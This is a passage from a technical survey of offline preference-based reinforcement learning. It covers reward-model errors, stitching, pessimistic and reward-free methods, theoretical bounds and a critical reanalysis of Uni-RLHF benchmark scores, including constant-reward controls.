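| Corridor | 980 | 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 2.68 |
| Stairs | 20 | 1 | 4 | 2.24 | 1.76 |

The penalty makes the policy take the corridor, which earns 3, instead of the stairs, which earn 1. If $c$ is below 5.2, the penalty is too weak and the stairs still score higher. If the stairs were really worth 4, the same penalty would make the policy take the corridor and earn 3 instead of 4.

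CQL and TD3BC have a similar effect without counting recordings. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) explains that CQL acts on the value estimates and TD3BC on the policy.

Pessimism worked in this example because the overrated action was also rare. Suppose instead that the robot took each way 500 times, but hardly any of the stair runs had labels. Both actions then have a penalty of 0.45, and the stairs score higher, at 3.55 to 2.55. The penalty depends on the number of recordings, while the reward error depends on the labels. A dataset of a million steps with only 2,000 answers can therefore contain a lot of behaviour that was recorded often but has an inaccurate learned reward.

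### Misleading combinations of recorded steps

Offline algorithms can join parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. It is usually an advantage, and it is how Shin and colleagues' agent learned to circle a maze from trips between random points. Tu and colleagues show how a reward error can turn it into a weakness. Here is a version of their example with the delivery robot:

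| Route | True rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance, corridor, address | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Entrance, lobby, exit | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Loading bay, lobby, address | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Entrance, lobby, address (never recorded) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

The learned reward gives every recorded route its correct return, so no comparison of those routes can reveal the error. But from the entrance, it predicts a return of 7 for crossing the lobby and 6 for taking the corridor, so a robot there chooses the lobby and gets a true return of 5. Every step of that route appears in the dataset, so pessimism about unrecorded actions doesn't prevent the mistake.

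Their remedy, DTR, builds on the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict recorded actions from the situation and the return that followed. When someone asks for a high return, it reproduces the recordings that achieved one. From the entrance, the recorded returns are 6 and 1, so a request for 6 leads down the corridor. DTR combines this imitation loss with a Q-function:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \hat a)\big]$$

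Here $\hat a$ is the policy's action. The coefficient $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and then gets more freedom to stitch. When deployed, the network generates actions for five target returns, and the robot takes the one with the highest Q-value. The protection is therefore partial, because a Q-function that overrates the lobby still influences the final choice of action.

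With the Uni-RLHF labels, DTR averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.4 for the earlier method FTB, 73.3 for IQL and 51.9 for TD3BC. More than half of DTR's lead over FTB comes from one dataset, hopper-medium, where DTR scored 90.7 and FTB 61.9. The FTB scores come from the FTB paper, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Keeping $\lambda$ constant lowered DTR's average to 79.6. These scores fit the stitching explanation, but Tu and colleagues did not count how often the policies followed misleading stitched routes on the benchmark tasks.

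On the six locomotion datasets that both papers use, DTR averages 87.5 with a single-step reward model, while PrefMoE with IQL averages 84.3. The policy algorithms differ, so these scores don't settle which reward model is better. They do show that single-step rewards can lead to much better policies than they did in the PrefMoE comparison, where the average was 60.7.

### Keeping the reward and the values in check

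A policy that scores better and better on the learned reward while doing worse on the true one is over-optimising. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, address two sources of the problem. One is that a single label favours an infinite gap between two returns. STAR smooths the labels, so that a clear preference counts as $1 - \varepsilon$ for the winner and $\varepsilon$ for the loser. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

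$$\hat R(\sigma^+) - \hat R(\sigma^-) = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap is 2.2, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 4.6. This stops the rewards from growing without limit, but it sets the same target for narrow and overwhelming wins. In the tests, large values of $\varepsilon$ worked best with few labels and small values with many.

The other source is the Q-function. STAR trains a second, conservative Q-function that considers only recorded actions, and keeps the policy close to the actions that this one favours. On a cheetah-running task, an earlier method overestimated the value of its policy by 25%, and STAR by 7%. That measurement, like the tests that removed each part of STAR in turn, comes from training by interaction with scripted labels. The offline evidence consists of final scores with Kim and colleagues' human labels:

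| Tasks | Preference Transformer | IPL | DTR | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes (4 datasets) | 49.4 | 16.7 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Locomotion (4 datasets) | 83.7 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Robot arm (4 datasets) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

According to its abstract, STAR improves on the state of the art by 29.7% in the offline setting. On the maze and locomotion datasets combined, it outperforms DTR by about 4% and Preference Transformer by about 13%. Standard deviations on the mazes reach 17 points, so the difference from DTR could easily be due to chance. IPL, which trains no separate reward model, did best on the robot arm.

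OPRIDE, by Yang and colleagues, uses a simpler remedy. It lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. This is pessimistic only when values are positive. If the future value is 10, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces its contribution from 9.9 to 9. But if each step has a reward of −1 and the future value is −10, the same change raises the contribution from −9.9 to −9, which makes the uncertain state look better.

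### What theory can guarantee

A learner can also be pessimistic about the reward itself. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner that keeps every reward that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose worst-case value across these rewards is highest. In the staircase example, with both ways recorded 500 times, few labels rule out rewards that make the stairs bad. The set would include some of these rewards, so the policy would avoid the stairs.

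Earlier guarantees covered only linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues extended them to general classes of reward function, including neural networks, and to datasets that cover only part of the possible behaviour. According to Tu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues assume that policy training finds the best policy for the chosen reward. Tu and colleagues' own bound drops this assumption and adds a term for errors in the value estimates. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) divides its bound in the same way. One part shrinks with the number of comparisons and the other with the amount of recorded behaviour, so a hundred times more recordings can't compensate for having too few labels. Tu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover DTR, because it concerns a learner that uses the least favourable reward and DTR averages three networks.

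Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask what it costs to have one label per trajectory instead of a reward at every step. Their algorithm, OPAC, is a pessimistic actor–critic, which alternates between a critic that evaluates the policy and an actor that improves it. In each round, the critic picks a reward $r$ and a value function $f$ together by minimising

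$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}(\pi, r, f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

The first term measures how much higher the critic values the policy's actions than the recorded ones, so minimising it makes the critic as unfavourable to the policy as the evidence allows. The Bellman term penalises values that don't fit the reward and the recorded transitions. The last term is the usual cross-entropy loss on comparisons, here of whole trajectories. The actor then makes high-value actions more likely. After the last round, OPAC picks one of its policies at random for each run.

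Let $H$ be the number of steps in a trajectory, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each, and $n$ the number of labelled pairs. If the function classes are rich enough and OPAC runs for enough rounds, the return it loses compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the dataset shows it. If the best policy always took the stairs and 20 of 1,000 recorded runs did so, $C$ would be 50. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to $C$, and halving the permitted loss requires four times as many. Doubling the length of the task requires 16 times as many for the same loss, or four times as many if the permitted loss is a fixed share of the maximum return.

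The formula leaves out a constant for the comparisons, and that constant depends on the range of returns. A comparison gives the most information about the size of the gap between two returns when they are close. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 for equal returns and 0.00005 for a difference of 10, where the answer is almost certain. Returns can vary widely in long tasks, so the constant could be large.

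Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better when each trajectory has a numerical score instead of a comparison, even with no randomness, two actions per step and good coverage. The number of trajectories needed is $H$ times the known lower limit for data with a reward at every step, because the score compresses all the step rewards into one number.

These results depend on the return being a sum of step rewards. Suppose a delivery counts only if the robot makes the right choice at each of 20 junctions, and the recorded robot chose at random between two directions. Every correct choice appears in half the recordings, so coverage is good. But only about one run in a million succeeds, and a failed run doesn't show where the mistake was. Ren and Xie prove that for all-success tasks with $H$ steps, the number of scored trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$. With 20 steps, their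 bound requires about 262,000 to bring the expected loss in success probability below 1/8. Comparisons would hardly help, since nearly every pair would consist of two failures. Learning can still be efficient when step rewards are combined in other ways, provided that different step rewards lead to noticeably different outcomes and the value estimates preserve those differences.

### Skipping the reward model

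Errors in a learned reward can't mislead a policy that never uses one. Several methods train on the comparisons directly. OPPO, as Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe it, trains a policy that takes a summary of a trajectory as an extra input, and uses preferences to find a summary that leads to good behaviour. DPPO scores policies by how well they agree with the preferred segments. Contrastive preference learning starts from the regret reading of comparisons. Under that reading, the score of a segment is the total log-probability that a good policy would give its actions, which leads to

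$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_t \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) \,-\, \sum_t \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)\right)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale factor. If a policy takes the preferred action with probability 0.6 and the rejected one with probability 0.2, one-step clips and $\alpha = 1$ give 0.75. Training raises this number by changing the policy, and there is no Q-function whose errors could build up.

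Without a Q-function, however, these methods have no way to identify when parts of two mediocre recordings could be combined into a good one. Tu and colleagues argue that this limits how far such methods can improve on the dataset. In a test on four point-navigation tasks with exploratory data and scripted labels, DPPO and OPPO earned average returns of 16 and 24, while OPRL, which learns a reward, earned 338. OPRL was helped by being able to select which comparisons to have labelled. IPL, which falls between these two approaches, trains a Q-function on the comparisons and derives a reward from the difference between successive values. It worked well on the robot arm in the STAR comparison but badly on the mazes.

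Skipping reward learning also makes it harder to use other kinds of feedback. The losses of OPPO, DPPO and contrastive preference learning need a preferred and a rejected segment. Researchers can convert rankings, corrections and ratings into such pairs, and a policy can imitate demonstrations directly. Stops are harder to use because the hazard model needs the return lost at each step. Researchers also lose a reward they could inspect, use to label another dataset, or reuse when the environment changes, as Baur and colleagues did.

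### Learning the environment first

The June 2026 method FB-PbRL, from the same paper by Yang, Hsu and colleagues, first uses the recordings to learn a successor measure, and uses the preferences later. The successor measure is how often a policy will visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. Suppose the robot will be in the lift after one step and at the address after two. With a discount factor of 0.9, those visits count as 0.9 and 0.81. If the reward is 1 at the address and −0.5 in the lift, the value is 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. If the reward changed, only this sum would have to be recalculated.

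The network $F$ represents where an action leads, and the network $B$ represents the states it leads to. Their outputs and the task description $z$ are all vectors of a few hundred numbers. The value of an action is $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. To find $z$, the method averages $B$ over each segment and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the cosine similarity between each average and $z$. It then adjusts $F$, $B$ and the policy to the task.

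By the paper's own derivation, before the networks are adjusted, the loss is the ordinary preference loss for a reward of $B(s)^\top z$. The method therefore still has a reward model, although the paper presents it as learning without one. That model is a short list of numbers, $z$, instead of a separate network, which makes it harder to overfit. The similarity in the loss also lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between two similarities is at most 2 and no predicted preference can exceed 0.88.

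FB-PbRL did well with 2,000 scripted comparisons and data from unguided exploration. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each simulated body. The middle column uses the same preparation but learns an ordinary reward model from the comparisons:

| Body | Best earlier preference method | Preparation plus reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
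| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

On the first two bodies, about 70% of the improvement comes from pretraining on the recordings rather than from dropping the separate reward model. Poor data coverage remains a problem. In one navigation task, the data included few visits to the corner where the goal was, and FB-PbRL scored 6, compared with 78 for the best earlier method.

The tests with human labels covered three manipulation datasets. FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and 89.0 on two pen-turning datasets, while DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as LiRE. The pen comparison omits a standard reward model followed by IQL, which scored 99.8 and 93.7 in Tu and colleagues' table, though with different labels.

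As published, this approach uses only comparisons, but it could in principle accept other kinds of feedback more easily than OPPO or DPPO can. The likelihoods for ratings, demonstrations and stops require a reward and action values, and this approach provides both for any $z$.

### From stored preferences to a new task

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) uses offline preferences to prepare for online learning. It trains a reward model on human comparisons from several source tasks, together with a network that represents what distinguishes the preferred segment in each pair. On a new task, the robot starts with this reward model and acts in the environment. The method matches pairs of the robot's new trajectories with similar pairs from the source tasks and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. It then updates the reward model with these labels as the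 policy learns.

Nobody has to label the new task, and the robot may have a different body from those in the source tasks. Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with human feedback on the new task. PrefO2O relies on people wanting similar things in both tasks, such as efficient movement and a steady grip. If a delivery robot learned in offices to prefer the shortest route, the copied labels would also favour short routes in a hospital at night, even if the staff cared more about quiet.

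## Benchmark results with human labels

Researchers often test learned rewards with scripted labels or a few hundred human ones. The benchmark in Uni-RLHF (Yuan et al., 2024) uses 2,000 human comparisons per task, for walking robots, mazes, a robot hand, driving and Atari games. It also includes policies trained with scripted labels and with the true reward, so readers can estimate how much performance is lost by learning the reward from human labels.

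### Locomotion, mazes and a robot hand

Most of the recordings come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Nine of its datasets cover locomotion, with three kinds of recording for each of three simulated bodies. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings come from a policy's training up to that level, and "medium-expert" recordings combine medium and expert runs. Six more datasets show a four-legged robot in mazes, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The last nine show a robot hand turning a pen, opening a door or hammering a nail.

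For each dataset, Yuan and colleagues train policies with IQL, CQL and TD3BC and vary the source of the rewards. The reward model is either a step-wise network or a transformer that reads the whole segment. The table gives average normalized scores, where an expert scores 100:

| Tasks | Algorithm | True reward | Scripted labels, step-wise | Human labels, step-wise | Human labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
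| Locomotion | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Mazes | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Mazes | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Mazes | TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand | TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

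Yuan and colleagues conclude that IQL is the most dependable of the three algorithms. The human-label results support this except on locomotion with a transformer, where TD3BC is slightly ahead. With a step-wise model, IQL loses about 8 points on locomotion when human labels replace the true reward. It loses as much with scripted labels, so human mistakes can't be the main cause. The loss seems to come from learning a reward from 2,000 comparisons.

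The averages for human and scripted labels are close partly because larger differences cancel out. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL scores 87.1 with human labels and 70.1 with scripted ones, but on hopper-medium-expert it scores 94.3 and 107.7 respectively. For TD3BC on locomotion, scripted labels lead by 23 points with the step-wise reward model, while human labels lead by 8 with the transformer. Yuan and colleagues' claim that human labels can compete with scripted ones in most environments is reasonable for IQL. For the other two algorithms, the choice of reward model can matter more than whether the labels are human or scripted.

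### Does the transformer help?

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the transformer is more stable than the step-wise model and better on average, particularly where rewards are sparse. With human labels, the transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine rows. The exception is IQL on locomotion, the combination that later papers most often use as a baseline.

That exception comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where IQL scores 22.7 with the transformer and 87.1 with the step-wise model. Without that dataset, the transformer would lead by 74.9 to 71.6. But the transformer's lead with CQL also comes from this dataset, where CQL scores 53.0 with the transformer and 1.8 with the step-wise model. Without it, the two models are level at about 56. In the mazes, where rewards are sparse, the transformer helps CQL a great deal but hardly helps IQL.

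In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran these baselines on the same human labels, with five training runs instead of three. The transformer's score with IQL on hopper-medium-replay rose from 22.7 to 88.8. With TD3BC on hopper-medium, it fell from 99.4 to 22.4. Yuan and colleagues had reported standard deviations below 1 for both original scores, so the spread across three runs did not indicate that a second team could get such different results. Three runs on one set of labels also can't show how much the scores would change with labels from other people.

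Over all nine locomotion datasets, the individual rerun scores with IQL average 75.7 for the transformer and 72.4 for the step-wise model. The paper prints these averages as 71.5 and 72.7, which reverses the order of the two models. The printed averages or some of the individual scores must be wrong, so the rerun doesn't settle the question either.

### Two suspicious results with the true reward

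CQL averages 2.1 on the robot hand with the true reward and about 40 with learned ones. The whole gap comes from the three datasets of expert recordings:

| Expert dataset | CQL, true reward | CQL, human labels, step-wise | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | −1.4 | 121.1 | 128.1 |
| Door | −0.3 | 102.6 | 106.7 |
| Hammer | 0.3 | 117.7 | 128.7 |

On the other six hand datasets, CQL averages 3.4 with either reward. IQL does well on the expert recordings with the true reward, so the recordings and that reward can't be the problem. CQL may have become unstable at the scale of the true rewards, or the true-reward runs may have used different settings. Either way, the gap isn't evidence that people's comparisons contain information the true reward lacks.

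The other problem is that TD3BC's true-reward scores for the Walker2d body, 80.91 ± 3.17, 82.15 ± 3.03 and 111.72 ± 0.86, are identical to IQL's, including the standard deviations. TD3BC's true-reward score on hopper-medium-replay, 64.42 ± 21.52, also matches an IQL score with scripted labels and a transformer. Two different algorithms wouldn't produce such matches by chance, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the table. The nine TD3BC entries also average 76.05, not the printed 76.45.

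Four of TD3BC's nine true-reward scores on locomotion are therefore doubtful, so they can't show how much its performance drops with a learned reward. If the Walker2d scores are actually TD3BC's, IQL's average of 81.6 is also wrong.

### Driving

The driving tasks use IQL and count how often the car succeeds. The standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.04.

| Scenario | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
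|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Another car cuts in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Rewards learned from human labels match the true reward on average because they beat it on the left turn, though they do worse in the other two scenarios. The "true reward" is a hand-written formula with eight terms, including penalties for lane changes and time, while the score depends only on success. For the left turn, the workers were told to rank reaching the finish line above everything else, so their answers reflected success more directly than the formula did. This could explain why the learned reward did better there.

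The policies may not have improved on the recorded driving. Each driving dataset contains 800 runs by an agent that succeeds 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by one that succeeds at least 95% of the time. Between 51% and 84% of the recorded runs should therefore succeed, and the policies' average success rate of 0.71 is within that range.

Yuan and colleagues describe the policy trained on human labels as more conservative and more obedient to the rules. In their example of a left turn, this policy waits behind another vehicle, while the policy trained on the true reward hits it. Their measurements provide little evidence that the policies differ this way in general. The policy trained on human labels drives more slowly when cruising (12.6 against 13.7), but slightly faster in the other two scenarios. The comfort measure, which sums sudden changes in acceleration and turning, differs between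 the policies by less than the spread between runs. They do not report how often either policy broke traffic rules.

### Atari

For five Atari games, Yuan and colleagues train a reward model on screen images and a policy with a version of CQL for discrete actions. The table gives game scores with standard deviations:

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
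| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Human labels have a higher average than scripted labels in every game, and Yuan and colleagues write that they consistently outperform them. But the differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are well within the spread of results. The advantage is clear in Breakout and likely in Qbert. Breakout is also where human labels fall furthest short of the true reward, although the true-reward runs there vary enormously.

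Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward function misses. This is hard to reconcile with the instructions for three of the games, in which workers were told to prefer the clip with more points. It also doesn't explain why noticing other things would raise the game score. Perhaps people sometimes reward good play that hasn't yet earned points by the end of a clip, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

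### Scores since 2024

Three later papers train on Uni-RLHF's human labels. They cover different datasets, so the table gives averages over all nine locomotion datasets and over the six that every paper includes (medium-replay and medium-expert). The table also includes IQL with the true reward for reference. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| Study | Reward model | Policy algorithm | Nine datasets | Six datasets |
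|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Uni-RLHF (2024) | Step-wise | IQL | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| Tu and colleagues (2024) | Step-wise | DTR | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| Pang and colleagues (2025) | Diffusion | IQL | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| Pang and colleagues (2025) | Diffusion | TD3BC | 81.2 | 84.9 |
| Pang and colleagues (2025) | Diffusion | DTR | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, PrefMoE (2026) | Four-expert transformer | IQL | – | 83.5 |
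| Yuan and colleagues, Uni-RLHF (2024) | True reward | IQL | 81.6 | 89.7 |

DTR, from December 2024, still has the best comparable average across all nine datasets. Tu and colleagues also list 85.1, but that column seems to use the best checkpoint from each run, and choosing it requires the true reward. They describe DTR's scores with learned rewards as comparable to its scores with true rewards, so a better reward model may not raise them much.

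Pang and colleagues' reward model is built differently from the others. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data, and it makes smaller errors on data like its training examples. Theirs receives a single recorded step together with a tag, "preferred" or "rejected". Training lowers the error when the tag fits the segment that the step came from and raises it when the tag doesn't fit. If a step's squared error is 0.1 with the first tag and 0.7 with the second, the model treats it as preferred with probability

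$$D = \frac{e^{-0.1}}{e^{-0.1} + e^{-0.7}} = 0.646$$

and gives it a reward of $-\ln(1 - D) = 1.04$. The full method averages this over several noise levels. Every step of a winning segment counts as a good example, including its mistakes. If the delivery robot's route B beats route C, for instance, the step spent waiting for the lift counts as preferred too, and only other comparisons can correct that.

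This model helps some policy algorithms more than others. In Pang and colleagues' own runs, it raises the nine-dataset average from 45.9 to 81.2 with TD3BC, from 72.4 to 79.3 with IQL, and only from 81.5 to 82.5 with DTR.

It also needs surprisingly few labels. With IQL, it averaged 81.3 using 50 comparisons per dataset, 79.3 using all 2,000, and 65.0 using only two. Pang and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels can mislead the model, so adding more labels doesn't always help. It may also be that good results on these datasets don't require a very accurate reward.

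Differences between implementations can be larger than differences between methods. PrefMoE averages 83.5 (the paper prints 84.3), compared with 60.7 for its own step-wise baseline. But it averages only 2.3 points more than the step-wise baseline that Uni-RLHF reported with the same labels and policy algorithm. On the two mazes that both papers cover, Uni-RLHF's older baseline scores higher than PrefMoE, 61.1 to 55.0.

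Baseline scores also differ for the robot hand. On the six datasets without expert recordings, the step-wise model with IQL averages 21.1 in Uni-RLHF's benchmark and 38.1 in Tu and colleagues' version. The second figure is higher than the 28.6 that Uni-RLHF reports for IQL with the true reward. DTR has the highest average on these datasets at 49.1, which is 28 points above Uni-RLHF's baseline and 11 points above Tu and colleagues' baseline.

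Other recent papers use different labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses the smaller locomotion sets collected for Preference Transformer, in which domain experts labelled 100 or 500 pairs per dataset. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human labels for hopper-medium-replay and scripted labels for everything else. Yang and colleagues took the human labels for FB-PbRL from Preference Transformer and LiRE. They mostly avoided D4RL because offline algorithms can do well on some of its datasets even with a poor reward.

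### Attributes and keypoints

Yuan and colleagues tested other kinds of feedback on a much smaller scale. For attribute feedback, they trained a simulated walking robot with TD3BC, giving both the policy and the value network the desired strength of each attribute as an extra input. This let one policy pursue different targets, such as a faster walk, a longer stride or a more upright torso. In a 1,000-step run, they changed the targets every 200 steps, and the robot's measured speed and torso height changed accordingly.

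Another experiment tested whether the robot could look more or less human, a quality that no true reward measures. Five people watched three clips made with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1, without knowing which was which. All five correctly picked the most human-like clip, and four correctly picked the least human-like. If they had guessed at random, the chance of all five picking the most human-like clip would have been 1 in 243, so the difference was visible. But with only one clip for each target, the test does not show how reliably the policy produces the difference. The experiment also did not compare the policy with one trained on ordinary preferences for human-like walking.

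Keypoints, which the policy receives as predicted subgoals, raised TD3BC's scores considerably in two mazes with a rolling ball instead of a walking robot:

| Maze | TD3BC | TD3BC with keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |

With three runs each, the gain is about 2.5 times its standard error in the medium maze and about 1.4 times in the large maze, so only the medium-maze gain is reasonably convincing. Neither gain is evidence of a better learned reward, because the keypoints guide only the policy.

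### Comparisons only

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their large-scale experiments cover only comparisons. They describe how to train on ratings and marked image regions but report no policy results for either. The attribute and keypoint tests use different tasks from the main benchmark, so no benchmark task has policy results for two kinds of human feedback or for a reward learned from both. The three later papers that reuse the labels also train on comparisons alone.

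Some studies have combined feedback types from real people, but under other conditions. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used human demonstrations and comparisons for Atari games while the policy kept interacting with the game, and Ghosal and colleagues' study of demonstrations and comparisons had seven participants. To find out whether a second type of feedback improves offline training, researchers would need both types from the same people on the same recordings. They would also need to spend as much of people's time on each type alone as on both together, since otherwise any gain could come from the extra labelling.

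## Whether a good policy score shows a good reward

When a policy trained on a learned reward scores well, researchers usually conclude that the reward model learned the task well. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The true return measures what people wanted.
- The same algorithm, trained on the same recordings with a bad reward, would have scored clearly lower.
- When one method outscores another, the cause is its reward and not its policy algorithm, its tuning or its handling of the data.

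The true return is the right measure when labels are scripted, because a program computes them from it, but it can be the wrong measure when people provide the labels. Uni-RLHF's written rules rank a normal gait above distance covered, while the hopper's true reward adds forward speed and time spent upright, then subtracts a small penalty for effort. A reward model that perfectly fits human labels that follow these rules could therefore lead to a lower score.

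To test the assumption about bad rewards, researchers can replace the learned reward with a trivial one and train again.

### Replacing the reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues replaced the reward at every recorded step in 17 D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with four offline algorithms. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. To measure how much the true reward matters, they compared the return of a policy trained on it with the returns of policies trained on the average reward and on zero reward and, apparently, with that of a policy that acts at random.

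$$\text{fall} = \frac{\text{true} - \text{best of the three}}{\text{true} - \text{worst of the three}}$$

In the small maze, this gives (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. If a trivial reward does at least as well as the true one, the fall counts as 0.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
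| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| Ring traffic, random | −42.5 | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 | 0% |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25% |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 17% |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 5% |
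| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 3% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 | −286 | 11% |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 | 1% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |

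Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a fall of more than 20%: the two mazes, merging traffic, half-cheetah random and kitchen complete. The mazes and the traffic task pass easily, but the other two are doubtful. On half-cheetah random, the fall is 19.98% before rounding, just below the limit, and AWR earned only 11 with the true reward, while CQL earned 3,141 from the same recordings. On kitchen complete, the zero reward ties with the true one to the decimal place given. The kitchen-mixed row contradicts the formula, which should give 0 because the constant reward did better than the true one. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), the workshop version, set the limit at 25%, which half-cheetah random would miss.

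A dataset can pass the constant-reward control with one policy algorithm and fail it with another. On half-cheetah medium-replay, replacing the true reward with a constant reduced AWR's return by 5% and CQL's by 80%, from 5,603 to 1,145. In the medium maze, the BEAR algorithm scored 29.8 with the constant reward and 18.6 with the true one. The control therefore has to use the same policy algorithm as the experiment it checks.

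With a zero reward, AWR weights all actions equally, so it copies the recordings. That explains why good recordings give good policies without any reward. A constant positive reward can favor actions that keep a run going, because a run that ends early collects less of it. On all five hopper datasets, where a fall ends the run, the constant reward beat the zero reward. In effect, it rewards the robot for staying upright, which is part of the hopper's true reward.

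### One dataset, opposite goals

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that the recordings don't demonstrate. In one, the robot had to reach a goal in the medium maze without crossing a forbidden region, and it learned the longer route from 25 chosen comparisons. In the open maze, they taught it to circle clockwise and counter-clockwise, to stay near the top, and to trace a "2" or a "Z".

A third set of tasks uses 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it. Each run lasts 200 steps and continues even when the pole swings below the cart. The table gives the average number of steps that show the desired behaviour:

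| Goal | Recorded runs | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spin it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

These tasks have a built-in control, because a zero reward is the same whichever direction the person wants. No single policy could spin the pole clockwise for 128 of 200 steps and counter-clockwise for 190, so at least one of those results must come from the preferences. The same reasoning applies to circling the maze in both directions, although the evidence there is plotted paths rather than scores.

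### How a wrong reward can produce a good policy

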